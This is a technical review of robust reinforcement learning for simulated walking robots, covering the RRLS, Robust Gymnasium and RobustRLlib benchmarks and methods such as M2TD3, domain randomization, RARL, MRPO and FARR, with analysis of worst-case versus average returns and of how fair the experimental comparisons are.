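For testing, the code divides each parameter's range into ten, according to the documentation from SuReLI, the research team behind the suite. Three parameters give 1,000 environments, each with fixed parameters. Zouitine and colleagues calculate worst-case and average returns from this grid as in the M2TD3 experiments.

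Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods on the three-parameter tasks, leaving out the pendulum. Plain TD3 was the reference, and the fifth method was NR-MDP, which mixes an adversary's action into the agent's. Every method trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds, using networks of the same size. However, the implementations differed. M2TD3 used its inventors' code and batches of 100 stored steps, while plain TD3 used code from a public library and batches of 256.

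RRLS ran each policy for five episodes per environment, which makes the minimum hard to estimate. Suppose a policy were equally good in all 1,000 environments, but its returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. The mean of five episodes would then have a standard deviation of about 220, and the lowest of 1,000 such means would fall about 720 points below the true value. With 30 episodes per environment, as in the M2TD3 experiments, the error would be about 300 points. The error is larger for policies with erratic returns, so both inconsistency and weakness in bad environments lower the grid's minimum.

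### A scale that runs from TD3 to M2TD3

Returns on the humanoid task are around 100,000 and on the hopper around 1,000, so averaging raw returns across robots would make little sense. Zouitine and colleagues convert each return v to a normalized score:

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|.

Plain TD3 scores 0 by definition. M2TD3 scores 1, because its return is higher than TD3's on every robot. A method that closes half the gap between them scores 0.5.

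On the walker, for example, the worst-case returns are 114 for TD3, 1,318 for DR and 2,214 for M2TD3. TD3 is 1,204 points below DR and 2,100 points below M2TD3, so DR's score is 1,204/2,100 = 0.57. The table shows the worst-case scores, with standard deviations over the ten seeds for DR.

| Robot | M2TD3 | DR | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.00 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
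| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Humanoid | 1.00 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.44 | −2.22 |
| Walker | 1.00 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.58 |

DR's standard deviation of 4.1 on the humanoid is large because of how the scores are normalized, and it doesn't show that training failed. The formula divides by M2TD3's lead over TD3 in worst-case return, which is only 7,324 points on the humanoid, where both methods score around 70,000. Dividing by this small gap turns DR's standard deviation of 30,049 points into 4.1. In raw returns, DR's standard deviation is 46% of its mean on the humanoid, less than the 59% on the walker.

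The gap between M2TD3 and TD3 is about 0.8 standard errors, so it could be chance, and another ten seeds might well put TD3 ahead. M2TD3 would then score −1 on the humanoid, and every other method's score there would change too.

This affects the overall means, which weight each robot equally. The humanoid accounts for about three quarters of NR-MDP's poor result, and without it NR-MDP's mean rises from −0.58 to −0.18. The humanoid also accounts for 40% of M2TD3's lead over DR, although the two methods differ on that robot by only about half a standard error.

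A score of 1 also does not mean that the robot copes with the worst environment. A scale with fixed reference points would show more clearly how well it copes. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, sets 0 at the return of a random policy and, for the walking robots, 100 at the return of an expert policy. For the hopper, those returns are −20 and 3,234. The next table converts the RRLS worst-case returns to this scale.

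| Robot | TD3 | RARL | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −2 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Hopper | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Walker | 2 | 8 | 29 | 48 |

On the hopper, the RRLS scores of 0.86 for DR and 1.00 for M2TD3 correspond to 8 and 9 points out of 100. M2TD3's worst-case return is 274, but a hopper that stood still would earn about 1,000. No method in the comparison keeps the hopper upright in its worst environment. The walker results are more useful because M2TD3 reaches about half of the expert's return there.

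### Worst-case and average results

M2TD3's worst-case lead over DR is clear only on the ant. On the walker, the lead is 1.8 standard errors. On the other three robots, the two methods are within 0.6 standard errors of each other, and DR is slightly ahead on the half-cheetah.

Plain TD3 earns 2,351 on average over the half-cheetah's grid and −546 in the worst environment, so changed dynamics clearly hurt its performance a lot. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that robust training is less necessary for the half-cheetah because it stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes, but a robot that stays balanced can still fail to run, or run backwards. The results show only that training for average performance was enough to recover much of the loss.

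M2TD3 also had uneven results in a later test. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares M2TD3 with a new method, AD-RRL, and gives M2TD3 twice as many training samples. M2TD3 did better on the walker when the physics parameters changed, but it got stuck at a poor policy on the hopper. In one of the easier environments, its return fell substantially late in training.

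The text of the RRLS paper contradicts its table of scores on how RARL and DR compare in the worst case. According to the text, DR outperforms RARL except on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, but in the table DR is ahead on those three robots and RARL is ahead on the ant and the humanoid. The raw returns match the table. RARL's lead on the ant is substantial (960 against 20, or about 3.5 standard errors), while its lead on the humanoid is well within the noise.

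On average return, DR is first on every robot.

| Robot | DR | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Half-cheetah | 2.31 | 1.00 | −1.30 | −0.58 |
| Hopper | 2.08 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.85 |
| Humanoid | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 1.22 | 1.00 | −0.35 | −1.08 |
| Mean | 1.68 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

DR's lead over M2TD3 in average performance is more than four standard errors on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper, so it has better statistical support than M2TD3's lead in the worst case. On the walker and humanoid, DR's lead could be chance. M2TD3 still improves on plain TD3 in both average and worst-case performance, which is unusual for a method that ignores the average during training. This is probably because TD3 trained on only one combination of parameters, far from most of the grid, so almost any exposure to other masses helps.

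RARL's average return is below plain TD3's on three robots, even though its worst-case return is higher on all five. On the half-cheetah, RARL averages 207 points, compared with 2,351 for TD3. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of how robust training can produce policies of little practical use. Too little training is another possible cause. On the walker, RARL's training curve stabilized only towards the end of the 5 million steps, whereas TD3 and DR learned quickly at first.

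The RRLS returns for DR and M2TD3 are the same as those in the work on time-constrained robust MDPs, which largely the same team published in the same month. The two papers probably share training runs and should count as one replication of the original M2TD3 results.

### What RARL and NR-MDP trained on

RRLS offers RARL two kinds of uncertainty set, one with masses and friction and one with forces. Zouitine and colleagues say that RARL and NR-MDP trained on different sets, but not which set RARL used. Most of the evidence suggests that it used masses and friction. The description of the experiments names only the three-parameter sets. In their work on time-constrained MDPs, Zouitine and colleagues also trained an "oracle" version of RARL whose policy receives the current dynamics parameters as input, which makes sense only if the adversary controls those parameters.

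RARL's returns against its own adversary fit this reading. It averaged −74 on the half-cheetah, so it made no progress. Pushes of 3 newtons in each direction would hardly stop a trained runner, since the half-cheetah's torso alone weighs about 62 newtons, but an adversary that can change friction by a factor of 40 from one step to the next could stop it.

If this is right, RARL trained on the same parameters as DR and M2TD3, but under time-varying uncertainty. Its adversary could choose a new mass at every step, whereas the mass stays fixed for a whole episode in DR, M2TD3 and the test.

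In the time-constrained experiments, slowing the adversary raised RARL's average return on the static grid to about the level of DR. Against a new, slow-moving adversary, RARL's score rose from −0.08 to 1.46, almost the same as DR's. RARL's low average in RRLS therefore seems to come mostly from its adversary's speed. The comparison probably did not include the original version of RARL, which applies forces to the robot rather than changing its mass.

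NR-MDP trained against an adversary that disturbs the agent's actions, with the masses and friction kept at their defaults. The table compares its returns under that adversary with its returns on the test grid.

| Robot | Against its own adversary | Average on the grid | Worst case on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
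| Humanoid | 93,700 | 92,972 | 48,318 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

NR-MDP's policies run, hop and walk well under the disturbances they trained for. On the hopper and half-cheetah, they lose almost nine tenths of their return when the masses and friction change. This is poor transfer from one kind of disturbance to another, but it is little evidence of how NR-MDP would handle weak or faulty motors.

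The mismatch does not fully explain NR-MDP's last place, since plain TD3 also trained at the default masses and had a higher average return on four of the five robots. The strength of the adversary may have contributed. Tessler and colleagues found that slight changes in settings could radically change NR-MDP's performance. The RRLS paper lists hyperparameters for TD3 and M2TD3 but not for NR-MDP's adversary.

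For M2TD3 and DR, training closely matched the test, with the same parameters, the same ranges and no changes within an episode, so RRLS compares these two fairly. Its ranking of RARL and NR-MDP depends heavily on what the test varies, and the order could be different on the force-based sets. Zouitine and colleagues provide those sets but report no scores on them.

### No EPOpt and no tail average

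RRLS does not include EPOpt, so the suite has no scores for comparing it with DR or M2TD3. The code has ready-made components for randomizing parameters between episodes and for adversaries that change the dynamics or disturb actions, but none for selecting the worst episodes.

The base learner may be one obstacle. EPOpt selects from a batch of complete episodes, which suits TRPO and PPO, but TD3 updates after every step from its replay buffer. A TD3 version of EPOpt would have to wait for each episode to end before deciding whether to store it, and drop stored episodes that no longer belonged to the tail.

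The test would be simpler, because anyone who runs the standard grid already has the data. With 1,000 equally weighted environments, the CVaR at 10% is the average of the 100 lowest mean returns. It would be less sensitive to one unlucky environment than the minimum. Zouitine and colleagues report only the minimum and the average, so even if EPOpt did well on CVaR, the measure it was designed to improve, their results would not show it.

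### Robust Gymnasium

RRLS varies masses and friction and can also add forces or disturb actions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of disturbance. It has over 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. A disturbance can affect what the agent observes, the reward it receives, the action it carries out or the environment itself. It can be random or adversarial, and users can apply it at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

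One of the adversaries is a large language model that receives the robot's state and reward as text and returns altered state values. In a test on the ant, its attacks reduced PPO's return more than uniform random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

The benchmark overlaps little with the baselines in RRLS. Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC as ordinary learners, along with four robust methods:

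- OMPO, which is designed for dynamics that change during training;
- RSC, which alters training data so that the policy doesn't rely on misleading correlations;
- ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations;
- DBC, which learns to ignore irrelevant details in observations.

RARL, M2TD3, EPOpt and domain randomization as a named method are all missing.

The single-agent experiments used three seeds, and Gu and colleagues present the results as learning curves without tables of scores. On the half-cheetah, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to PPO's observations or actions. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, especially if the policy had not trained with noise. OMPO's return on the ant dropped significantly when the wind changed and gravity swung between normal and twice normal. On two robot-arm tasks, RSC was steadier than ATLA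 and DBC.

These tests of robust methods applied the disturbances during both training and testing, and none searched for the worst case. They therefore measure how well a method learns under disturbance, while RRLS measures how well a trained policy performs across a range of parameters.

### RobustRLlib

The newest of the three benchmarks, RobustRLlib, appeared in October 2026 and shares two authors with Robust Gymnasium. It implements 17 robust methods, including RARL and DR but not M2TD3 or EPOpt. Its main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms, with five seeds each.

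Chen and colleagues changed gravity, the robot's morphology and its motor strength on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, by 10% in the mildest tests and 40% in the most severe. On the scale with fixed reference points, the robust methods' lead over the ordinary ones across all tasks shrank from 10.3 points in the mildest tests to 5.1 in the most severe.

DR had a harder test here than in RRLS. On the three walking robots, it trained on changes of up to 10%, so most of the test settings lay outside its training range. RARL trained with pushes of up to 5 newtons. Together, RARL and DR gained an average of 6.6 points over their own base learners, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 to 9.6.

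In a separate test on the hopper, DR had the best score under changed dynamics among the methods that train by interacting with a simulator. Some of those changes were 60-newton shoves to the torso, which are closer to what RARL trains for. But part of DR's lead may come from its base learner, because this version of DR used SAC while RARL used PPO or TRPO, and learners like SAC that reuse old data generally scored higher on the walking robots.

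All the main scores are averages over test settings, so they do not show which method performs best in the worst case. A method can also perform well on average and still fail in another way. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physics, DR with PPO matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, which also limits strain on the arm's joints. SPiDR kept that strain within the allowed budget in 84% of episodes, while DR with PPO did so in none.

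## Methods that aim at both average and worst-case return

Domain randomization (DR) trains only for average return, and M2TD3 only for worst-case return. Several methods replace the strict minimum with a softer objective so that training can improve both. On many tasks, the resulting policies beat DR on both measures. Robustness therefore does not always reduce average return, though on some tasks it probably does.

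### MRPO's lower bound on the worst case

A policy's worst-case return can't be far below its average if all the environments behave alike. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, turn this idea into a training method called MRPO. Let w be the environment in which the current policy π has its lowest return. They prove that after an update to a new policy π′,

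R(π′, w) ≥ E[R(π′, ξ)] − [2γr/(1−γ)²]·E[T(w, ξ)] − [4r/(1−γ)²]·d(π, π′).

R is the discounted return, r is the largest possible reward in one step, and E averages over the training environments ξ. T measures how much the next-state probabilities differ between two environments after the same action. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two environments never lead to the same next state. The term d measures how much the update changes the policy's choice of actions, on the same scale.

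The bound rises if the average return rises, the training environments resemble the worst one, or the update is small. PPO already keeps updates small, so MRPO's new contribution is how it chooses environments.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for differing environments is 19,800·r times the average value of T. Discounted returns can only lie between −100r and 100r, so the bound falls below the lowest possible return once T averages more than about 0.01. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier torso generally leads to a slightly different next state, which makes T equal to 1. Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023) also note in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* that the bound can be vacuous unless the worst environment is very close to the average one.

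### How MRPO chooses its training environments

In each iteration, MRPO runs one episode in each of 100 randomly drawn environments and finds the one with the lowest return. It then gives every environment a score:

score = return − κ × (distance from the worst environment).

The distance is between parameter values such as density and friction, and κ sets its weight. PPO updates the policy on every environment that scores at least as high as the worst one, which means the environment's return must exceed the worst return by at least κ times its distance from the worst environment.

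Suppose only the torso mass varies, κ is 300, and the policy does worst at a mass of 9.

| Mass | Return | Lead over the worst | Lead required | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | 900 | 400 | 300 | Yes |
| 6 | 3000 | 2500 | 900 | Yes |
| 3 | 1400 | 900 | 1800 | No |

MRPO's selection rule keeps environments where the policy does well, along with hard environments that are similar to the worst one. Unlike EPOpt, MRPO can therefore keep learning from successful episodes. It drops the lightest robot, even though the policy also does badly on it, because that robot is very different from the heaviest one.

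Jiang and colleagues noticed that hard environments lie further apart when more parameters vary, so in their experiments they compared each score with the scores of the worst 10% of environments instead of the score of a single environment. On Hopper, they also tested fixed values of κ from 5 to 60. The smallest gave the best average return, and the largest gave the best return in the worst 10% of environments. Raising κ gradually during training did best on both measures.

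Jiang and colleagues also prove that MRPO's worst-case return never falls from one iteration to the next. The proof requires the exact return in every environment and the exact distance T between environments. It also assumes that the worst-case return is similar before and after each update, because the bound covers only the environment that was worst before the update, and a different one may be worst afterward.

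The theorem motivates the algorithm but does not cover the tested version, which does not meet these conditions. That version estimates each return from one episode, uses parameter distance in place of T, and sets κ by hand because the theoretical penalty would leave very few environments to train on.

### MRPO against DR and EPOpt

Jiang and colleagues compared MRPO with DR and EPOpt on six simulated tasks, with PPO as the base learner and four seeds per method. The table shows the average return over the training environments and over the worst 10% of them.

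| Task | Average: MRPO | DR | EPOpt | Worst 10%: MRPO | DR | EPOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2065 | 2305 | 1213 | 1878 | 1705 | 1069 |
| Hopper | 2257 | 2250 | 1903 | 2048 | 1254 | 1440 |
| Half-cheetah | 2537 | 2970 | 1810 | 2167 | 1883 | 1279 |
| Inverted pendulum | 929 | 907 | 843 | 351 | 239 | 332 |
| Double pendulum | 9185 | 8253 | 9222 | 5137 | 1355 | 5450 |
| Cart-pole | 999 | 996 | 895 | 988 | 962 | 791 |

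MRPO does better than DR in the worst 10% on all six tasks. Its average return is 10% lower on the walker and 15% lower on the half-cheetah, and equal or higher on the other four. The clearest gain is on the double pendulum, where its return in the worst 10% is almost four times DR's. On the walker, MRPO's lead of 173 points in the worst 10% is smaller than the variation between DR's runs.

EPOpt has lower average and worst-case return than DR on the walker, half-cheetah and cart-pole, so it did not achieve its objective there. It learned from only 10 episodes per iteration, as in the benchmark of Packer and colleagues. MRPO can use many more of its 100 episodes, so part of MRPO's advantage over EPOpt may come from larger batches.

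Jiang and colleagues also tested each method's best policies outside the training range. For example, they trained Hopper policies with joint or ground friction between 0.5 and 1.1, then tested them with values from 0.2 to 0.5. MRPO kept a high return over a wider range than the other methods on the four tasks they describe in detail.

### SoftM2TD3: a weighted average of the worst candidates

M2TD3 trains the policy only on the worst of its five candidate parameter settings. Because this objective seemed hard to optimize, Tanabe and colleagues also tested SoftM2TD3, which trains on a weighted average over all five. Each candidate's weight is the share of recent updates in which it was the worst.

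All five candidates start with a weight of 20%, so training at first resembles DR over five environments. If one candidate is nearly always the worst, its weight approaches 100% and the method turns into M2TD3.

SoftM2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than DR in 15 of the 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3. But it beat M2TD3 in only 9 tasks on worst-case return and 9 on average return. Its average return was higher than M2TD3's on all the ant and half-cheetah tasks, but by 12% at most, and was still well below DR's on most of them.

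The change also failed on the two tasks with smaller friction ranges, where DR's advantage had prompted the idea. Worst-case return was 5,070 on the half-cheetah, compared with 5,270 for M2TD3, and 2,230 on Hopper, compared with 2,880. One possible reason is that both methods use the same kind of critic to identify bad parameters, so errors in its estimates affect the weights as well as the minimum.

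### Relaxed state-adversarial training

Lien and colleagues' method, RAPPO, builds on state-adversarial training, in which the critic's target uses the lowest value among all states within a small distance ε of the next state, instead of the next state's own value. This changes only the training target, not the simulator's masses and friction or the robot's simulated position.

A critic that always uses the worst nearby state can become far too pessimistic. Lien and colleagues show this in a small grid with a goal and a trap. Squares near the goal also have worse neighbours, so the goal's high value never spreads through the grid, and the agent eventually learns to walk towards the trap.

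RAPPO therefore mixes the two cases, giving weight α to the ordinary next state and 1 − α to the worst nearby state. For example, if the ordinary next state is worth 100, the worst nearby state is worth 40 and α is 0.7, the mixture is worth 82. During training, the algorithm adjusts α to raise a lower bound on the worst-case return.

Lien and colleagues describe this bound as tighter than MRPO's because it replaces the largest reward with the amount by which the reward can change between nearby states. But its penalty has (1−γ)³ in the denominator instead of (1−γ)². With a discount factor of 0.99 and similar amounts of change in the environment, the new penalty is smaller only if the reward changes by less than about 0.5% of its maximum.

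In the experiments, an attack moved the robot to a worse nearby state after every step. The next table compares plain PPO, RAPPO and SCPPO (which always trains on the worst nearby state) under an attack as strong as the one in training. The figures are means over five seeds and 50 starting states.

| Robot | No attack: PPO | SCPPO | RAPPO | Attack: PPO | SCPPO | RAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
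| Half-cheetah | 5286 | 6157 | 6146 | 1996 | 1795 | 3087 |
| Hopper | 3330 | 2644 | 3301 | 494 | 773 | 1244 |
| Walker | 3781 | 4313 | 4608 | 763 | 985 | 2160 |
| Ant | 6075 | 5915 | 6022 | 1016 | 831 | 1038 |
| Humanoid | 5357 | 5410 | 5355 | 1802 | 1783 | 2537 |

RAPPO has a higher return than SCPPO on every robot under the attack that SCPPO trained for, and it loses almost no return without an attack. Full worst-case training therefore did not produce better policies even under that attack. However, returns vary widely between episodes, and the attack uses each policy's own value estimates, so a policy with a less accurate critic faces a weaker attack.

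Lien and colleagues also compared RAPPO with MRPO by changing gravity and the robot's size to between 60% and 140% of their normal values. RAPPO generally did better. MRPO had trained on changes of up to 20% in mass and friction, so this tested it on kinds of changes that its training had not included.

### Expectile critics and other soft minimums

A small change to the loss function can also make a critic's value estimates more pessimistic. An ordinary critic minimizes squared error, so it learns the mean of its training targets. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) weights the squared error by α when the target is above the current estimate and by 1 − α when it is below. The critic then learns an expectile, which equals the mean at α = 0.5 and moves towards the worst outcome as α decreases.

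Suppose the next state is worth 100 or 0 with equal probability. At α = 0.2, the critic converges to the value m that satisfies 0.2 × (100 − m) = 0.8 × m. This gives m = 20, which is between the minimum of 0 and the mean of 50.

An adversary that reweights the two outcomes would get the same figure. Clavier and colleagues use the fact that an expectile is the lowest average an adversary can reach by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor, if the largest factor is at most (1 − α)/α times the smallest. At α = 0.2 this ratio is 4, so the adversary gives the bad outcome a weight of 80% and the good one 20%.

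They applied the method to TD3, replacing its two critics with a single expectile critic. Even when trained only in the nominal environment, this version had a higher worst-case return than plain TD3 on all 15 tasks taken from the M2TD3 experiments. On Walker 1, for example, its worst-case return was 2,770, compared with 680 for plain TD3.

Adding DR made the method more competitive. DR with expectiles had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 in 9 of the 15 tasks and a higher average return in 14. It beat plain DR on both measures in 8 tasks. It did especially well on Hopper and the humanoid, but plain DR was better on both measures on all three half-cheetah tasks. Clavier and colleagues chose the best α for each task, which favours their method, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

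A newer method uses a different soft minimum. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, base their training target on

−(1/η)·log E[exp(−η·V)],

where V is the value of the next state and η determines how much bad outcomes count. For values of 100 and 0 with equal probability, this gives 38 at η = 0.01 and 14 at η = 0.05. A neural network chooses η for each situation, within a limit on how far the reweighted probabilities may move from the original ones.

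RAPO also trains on a set of simulators with different physical parameters, and samples more often from those where the policy performs poorly. Kim and Sreenath report that it outperforms earlier robust methods when the parameters fall outside the training range and maintains its performance within that range.

### FARR: excluding impossible environments

A soft minimum still gives weight to environments in which every policy fails. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduces FARR, a method that excludes those environments. The experimenter sets a threshold λ, and an environment counts as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible environment and otherwise tries to lower the agent's return.

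The simplest test of FARR is a small platform surrounded by lava. An adversary hides a goal, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, for up to 20 steps. If the agent steps into lava, the episode ends and it loses 15 points, even if the goal is there. Under the max-min objective, the adversary always hides the goal in the lava. The agent then learns to jump in immediately, because it would lose more than 15 points by searching the platform. DR leads to the same behaviour because most of the possible goal positions are in the lava. With λ = −10, FARR rules out those positions, and the agent learns to search the platform.

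Lanier and colleagues also tested FARR on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, with an adversary that controlled the distribution of horizontal pushes on the torso. Strong pushes could make the tasks nearly impossible, and max-min training consistently failed to produce a useful policy. FARR did well in the worst feasible environment across three feasibility thresholds per robot, while DR matched it only in some cases.

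This test favors FARR because the same λ defined both its training objective and the set of test environments. The thresholds were also low, ranging from 200 to 600 on Hopper, where an undisturbed hopper can earn about 1,000 by standing still.

FARR also requires a lot of extra training. To judge whether an environment is feasible, it trains a separate policy in that environment and checks the return. It finds new environments by random search, which would become inefficient with many uncertain parameters.

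### Minimax regret

Lanier and colleagues also compared FARR with minimax regret, an objective used in an earlier method called PAIRED. Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could earn in an environment and the return of the policy in question:

regret(π, ξ) = max R(π′, ξ) − R(π, ξ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Training minimizes the policy's largest regret. Suppose a robot may encounter a slippery floor, where the best possible return is 100, or a normal floor, where it is 1,000.

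| Policy | Return: slippery | Return: normal | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 300 | 90 | 700 |
| B | 60 | 950 | 60 | 50 |

The max-min objective selects A because its worst-case return is 90, compared with 60 for B. Minimax regret selects B, which scores 30 points less than A on the slippery floor but 650 more on the normal one. If the two floors are equally likely, B also has the higher average. If 99% of floors are slippery, A has the higher average, but B is still selected by minimax regret, whose choice does not depend on probabilities.

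An environment where every policy earns the same return has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. But some infeasible environments still produce regret. If the goal is in the lava, an agent that jumps in immediately loses about 15 points, while one that searches the platform for 20 steps loses 20. Searching has a regret of about 5, so the adversary still hides some goals in the lava. In the experiment, the resulting policy did worse than FARR's in the worst feasible case.

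Computing regret also requires an estimate of the best possible return, which Huang and colleagues get from a third agent. When their parameter β is 0.5, their adversary maximizes half the regret.

### Does robustness have to cost average return?

A true tradeoff exists if no policy is best in every environment. Suppose long strides earn 3,000 on a normal floor and 500 on ice, while short strides earn 1,500 on both. If the robot must choose its stride in advance, long strides have the higher average (1,750) and short strides have the higher minimum (1,500). A robot that detects the ice after a few steps and shortens its stride could avoid most of the loss, so the tradeoff depends partly on what the policy can sense and remember.

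*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) uses two models of the environment to show formally that the best policy for the nominal model can have a far lower worst-case return than the robust policy, with a gap proportional to 1/(1−γ). The largest possible return grows at the same rate, so the gap can be about as large as possible. If the nominal model has only one optimal policy, the robust policy must also have a lower return than that policy in the nominal model.

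Poor optimization is a different problem. A robust method with a lower worst-case return than DR has failed to maximize the worst case, because DR has found a better policy. Likewise, DR has failed to maximize average return if a robust method has a higher average. The next table shows how often each pattern occurs in the experiments of Tanabe et al., Jiang et al. and Clavier et al. For MRPO and EPOpt, "worst case" means the worst 10%.

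| Method compared with DR | Tasks | Better worst case, lower average | Better on both | Worse on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 19 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| SoftM2TD3 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| MRPO | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| EPOpt | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DR with expectiles | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

(SoftM2TD3 has one more task with a better worst case and the same average as DR.) Only 24 of the 65 comparisons show a better worst case but a worse average. In 40 others, one method does better on both measures, so the other fell short of its own objective. These counts are rough because many differences are within the noise and several rows share the same tasks and DR results.

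Even the 24 apparent tradeoffs may not be real, since a better policy might achieve both a higher average and a higher worst-case return. On the half-cheetah with three uncertain parameters, for example, the time-constrained version of M2TD3 beat DR on both, so DR's average was well below what was possible.

Which method performs better can also depend on training time. In the 2025 drone experiments of Marquis and colleagues, adversarial training produced higher mean and maximum error than random disturbances after 100 iterations, but lower mean and maximum error after 500. Neither result showed a tradeoff between average and worst-case performance.

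Robustness can also come with little loss of return in the nominal environment. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) trained SAC with an adversary that slightly shifts the next state in the critic's training target, much as in RAPPO. The adversary is a linear function of the state and action. To keep the policy and the adversary from cycling, they trained two adversaries and drew one at random at the start of each episode.

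They then changed the robots' masses and friction, which had stayed fixed during training. On the hopper, walker and ant, the adversarial policies earned high returns over a wider range of values than plain SAC, with little loss of return in the unchanged environment, where returns also varied less between runs.

On the half-cheetah and humanoid, adversarial training did not improve robustness. Stanton and colleagues suggest using the strongest adversary that does not noticeably lower the return in the unchanged environment. For these two robots, that adversary is so weak that training produces about the same policy as plain SAC. Their summary score is the area under the curve of returns, which resembles an average, so the experiments provide little evidence about the minimum return.

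*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to limit how much ordinary return is lost when training for robustness. Each update maximizes the ordinary return on the condition that the worst-case return does not fall below its previous level. The worst case is a distorted version of the policy's own behaviour, not a change in mass or friction. The exact worst-case return is hard to compute, so the algorithm uses a lower bound on the improvement in that return and adds a penalty when the policy violates the condition. If the condition held exactly, training could raise the ordinary return without losing robustness, but it would not necessarily make a fragile policy more robust.

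## What the comparisons hold equal and what they do not

A robust method can beat domain randomization (DR) because it is better, or because it had more data, a stronger base learner or more careful tuning. The main experiments differ in all three of these, and in how they measure the "worst case".

| Experiment | Base learner | Training budget | Methods trained on the test range | Seeds | Baselines | "Worst case" |
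|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, Rajeswaran and colleagues | TRPO | 150 or 200 iterations of 240 episodes | EPOpt at every ε | Not stated | TRPO in one environment, DR (ε = 1) | 10th percentile of returns |
| RARL, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* | TRPO | 100 or 500 iterations | None | 50 | TRPO | Percentiles over seeds, return against a new adversary |
| Packer and colleagues | A2C, PPO | 15,000 episodes | All for interpolation, none for extrapolation | 5 | A2C, PPO, RL² | Not measured |
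| RAP, Vinitsky and colleagues | PPO | 70 million steps | DR only | 10 | PPO, one adversary, DR | Not measured (mean over tests) |
| M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues | TD3 (DDPG for RARL and M3DDPG) | 2 to 5 million steps | All except plain TD3 | 10 | TD3, DR, RARL, M3DDPG | Grid minimum, 30 episodes per point |
| RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues | TD3 | 5 million steps | DR, M2TD3 and probably RARL | 10 | TD3, DR, RARL, NR-MDP | Grid minimum, 5 episodes per point |

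Returns from different rows are not comparable. For example, the RAP policies trained for 14 times as many steps as the RRLS policies. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which introduces a library for testing learned policies under attack, reports that most studies use their own code, disturbance sizes, measures and reporting style, which makes claims of robustness hard to reproduce or compare.

### Knowledge of the test range

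Domain randomization has an advantage if it is tested on the same range of masses and frictions it trained on, as in the validation environments of Vinitsky and colleagues. If it wins such a test, its lead may come only from having trained on that range, but if adversarial training still matches it, the adversary is clearly useful.

Experimenters can equalize this knowledge by using the range to set the adversary's strength, converting the largest possible extra mass into an equivalent force. This shows how well a method uses what engineers already know. They can instead test every method on a parameter that none of them varied in training, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did for EPOpt with Hopper's torso mass, to see how well a policy handles errors that nobody anticipated.

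### Episodes, steps and updates

Two methods trained for the same number of episodes can get very different amounts of data. In the 15,000 episodes that Packer and colleagues allowed, a hopper that always falls after 50 steps collects 750,000 steps of data, while one that always stays up for 1,000 steps collects 15 million. Methods that learn slowly at first therefore get less data to help them catch up.

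When the number of training steps is fixed, a DR policy whose episodes last longer trains on fewer parameter draws, because DR draws new parameters only when an episode ends. Five million steps make 100,000 episodes of 50 steps but only 5,000 full-length episodes of 1,000 steps. The three-parameter test grid has 1,000 points, so a DR policy that never falls trains on about five parameter draws per grid point.

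Methods given the same amount of simulation also don't necessarily learn from the same amount of data. After its warm-up, EPOpt at ε = 0.1 learns from only a tenth of its episodes, and RARL uses part of its simulation to train the adversary. If simulation is limited, the fair comparison gives every method the same total number of simulated steps, including the adversary's. If it is plentiful, it makes more sense to train every method until its results stop improving. Results from several stages of training allow both comparisons and also reveal reversals like the one in Marquis and colleagues' drone experiments.

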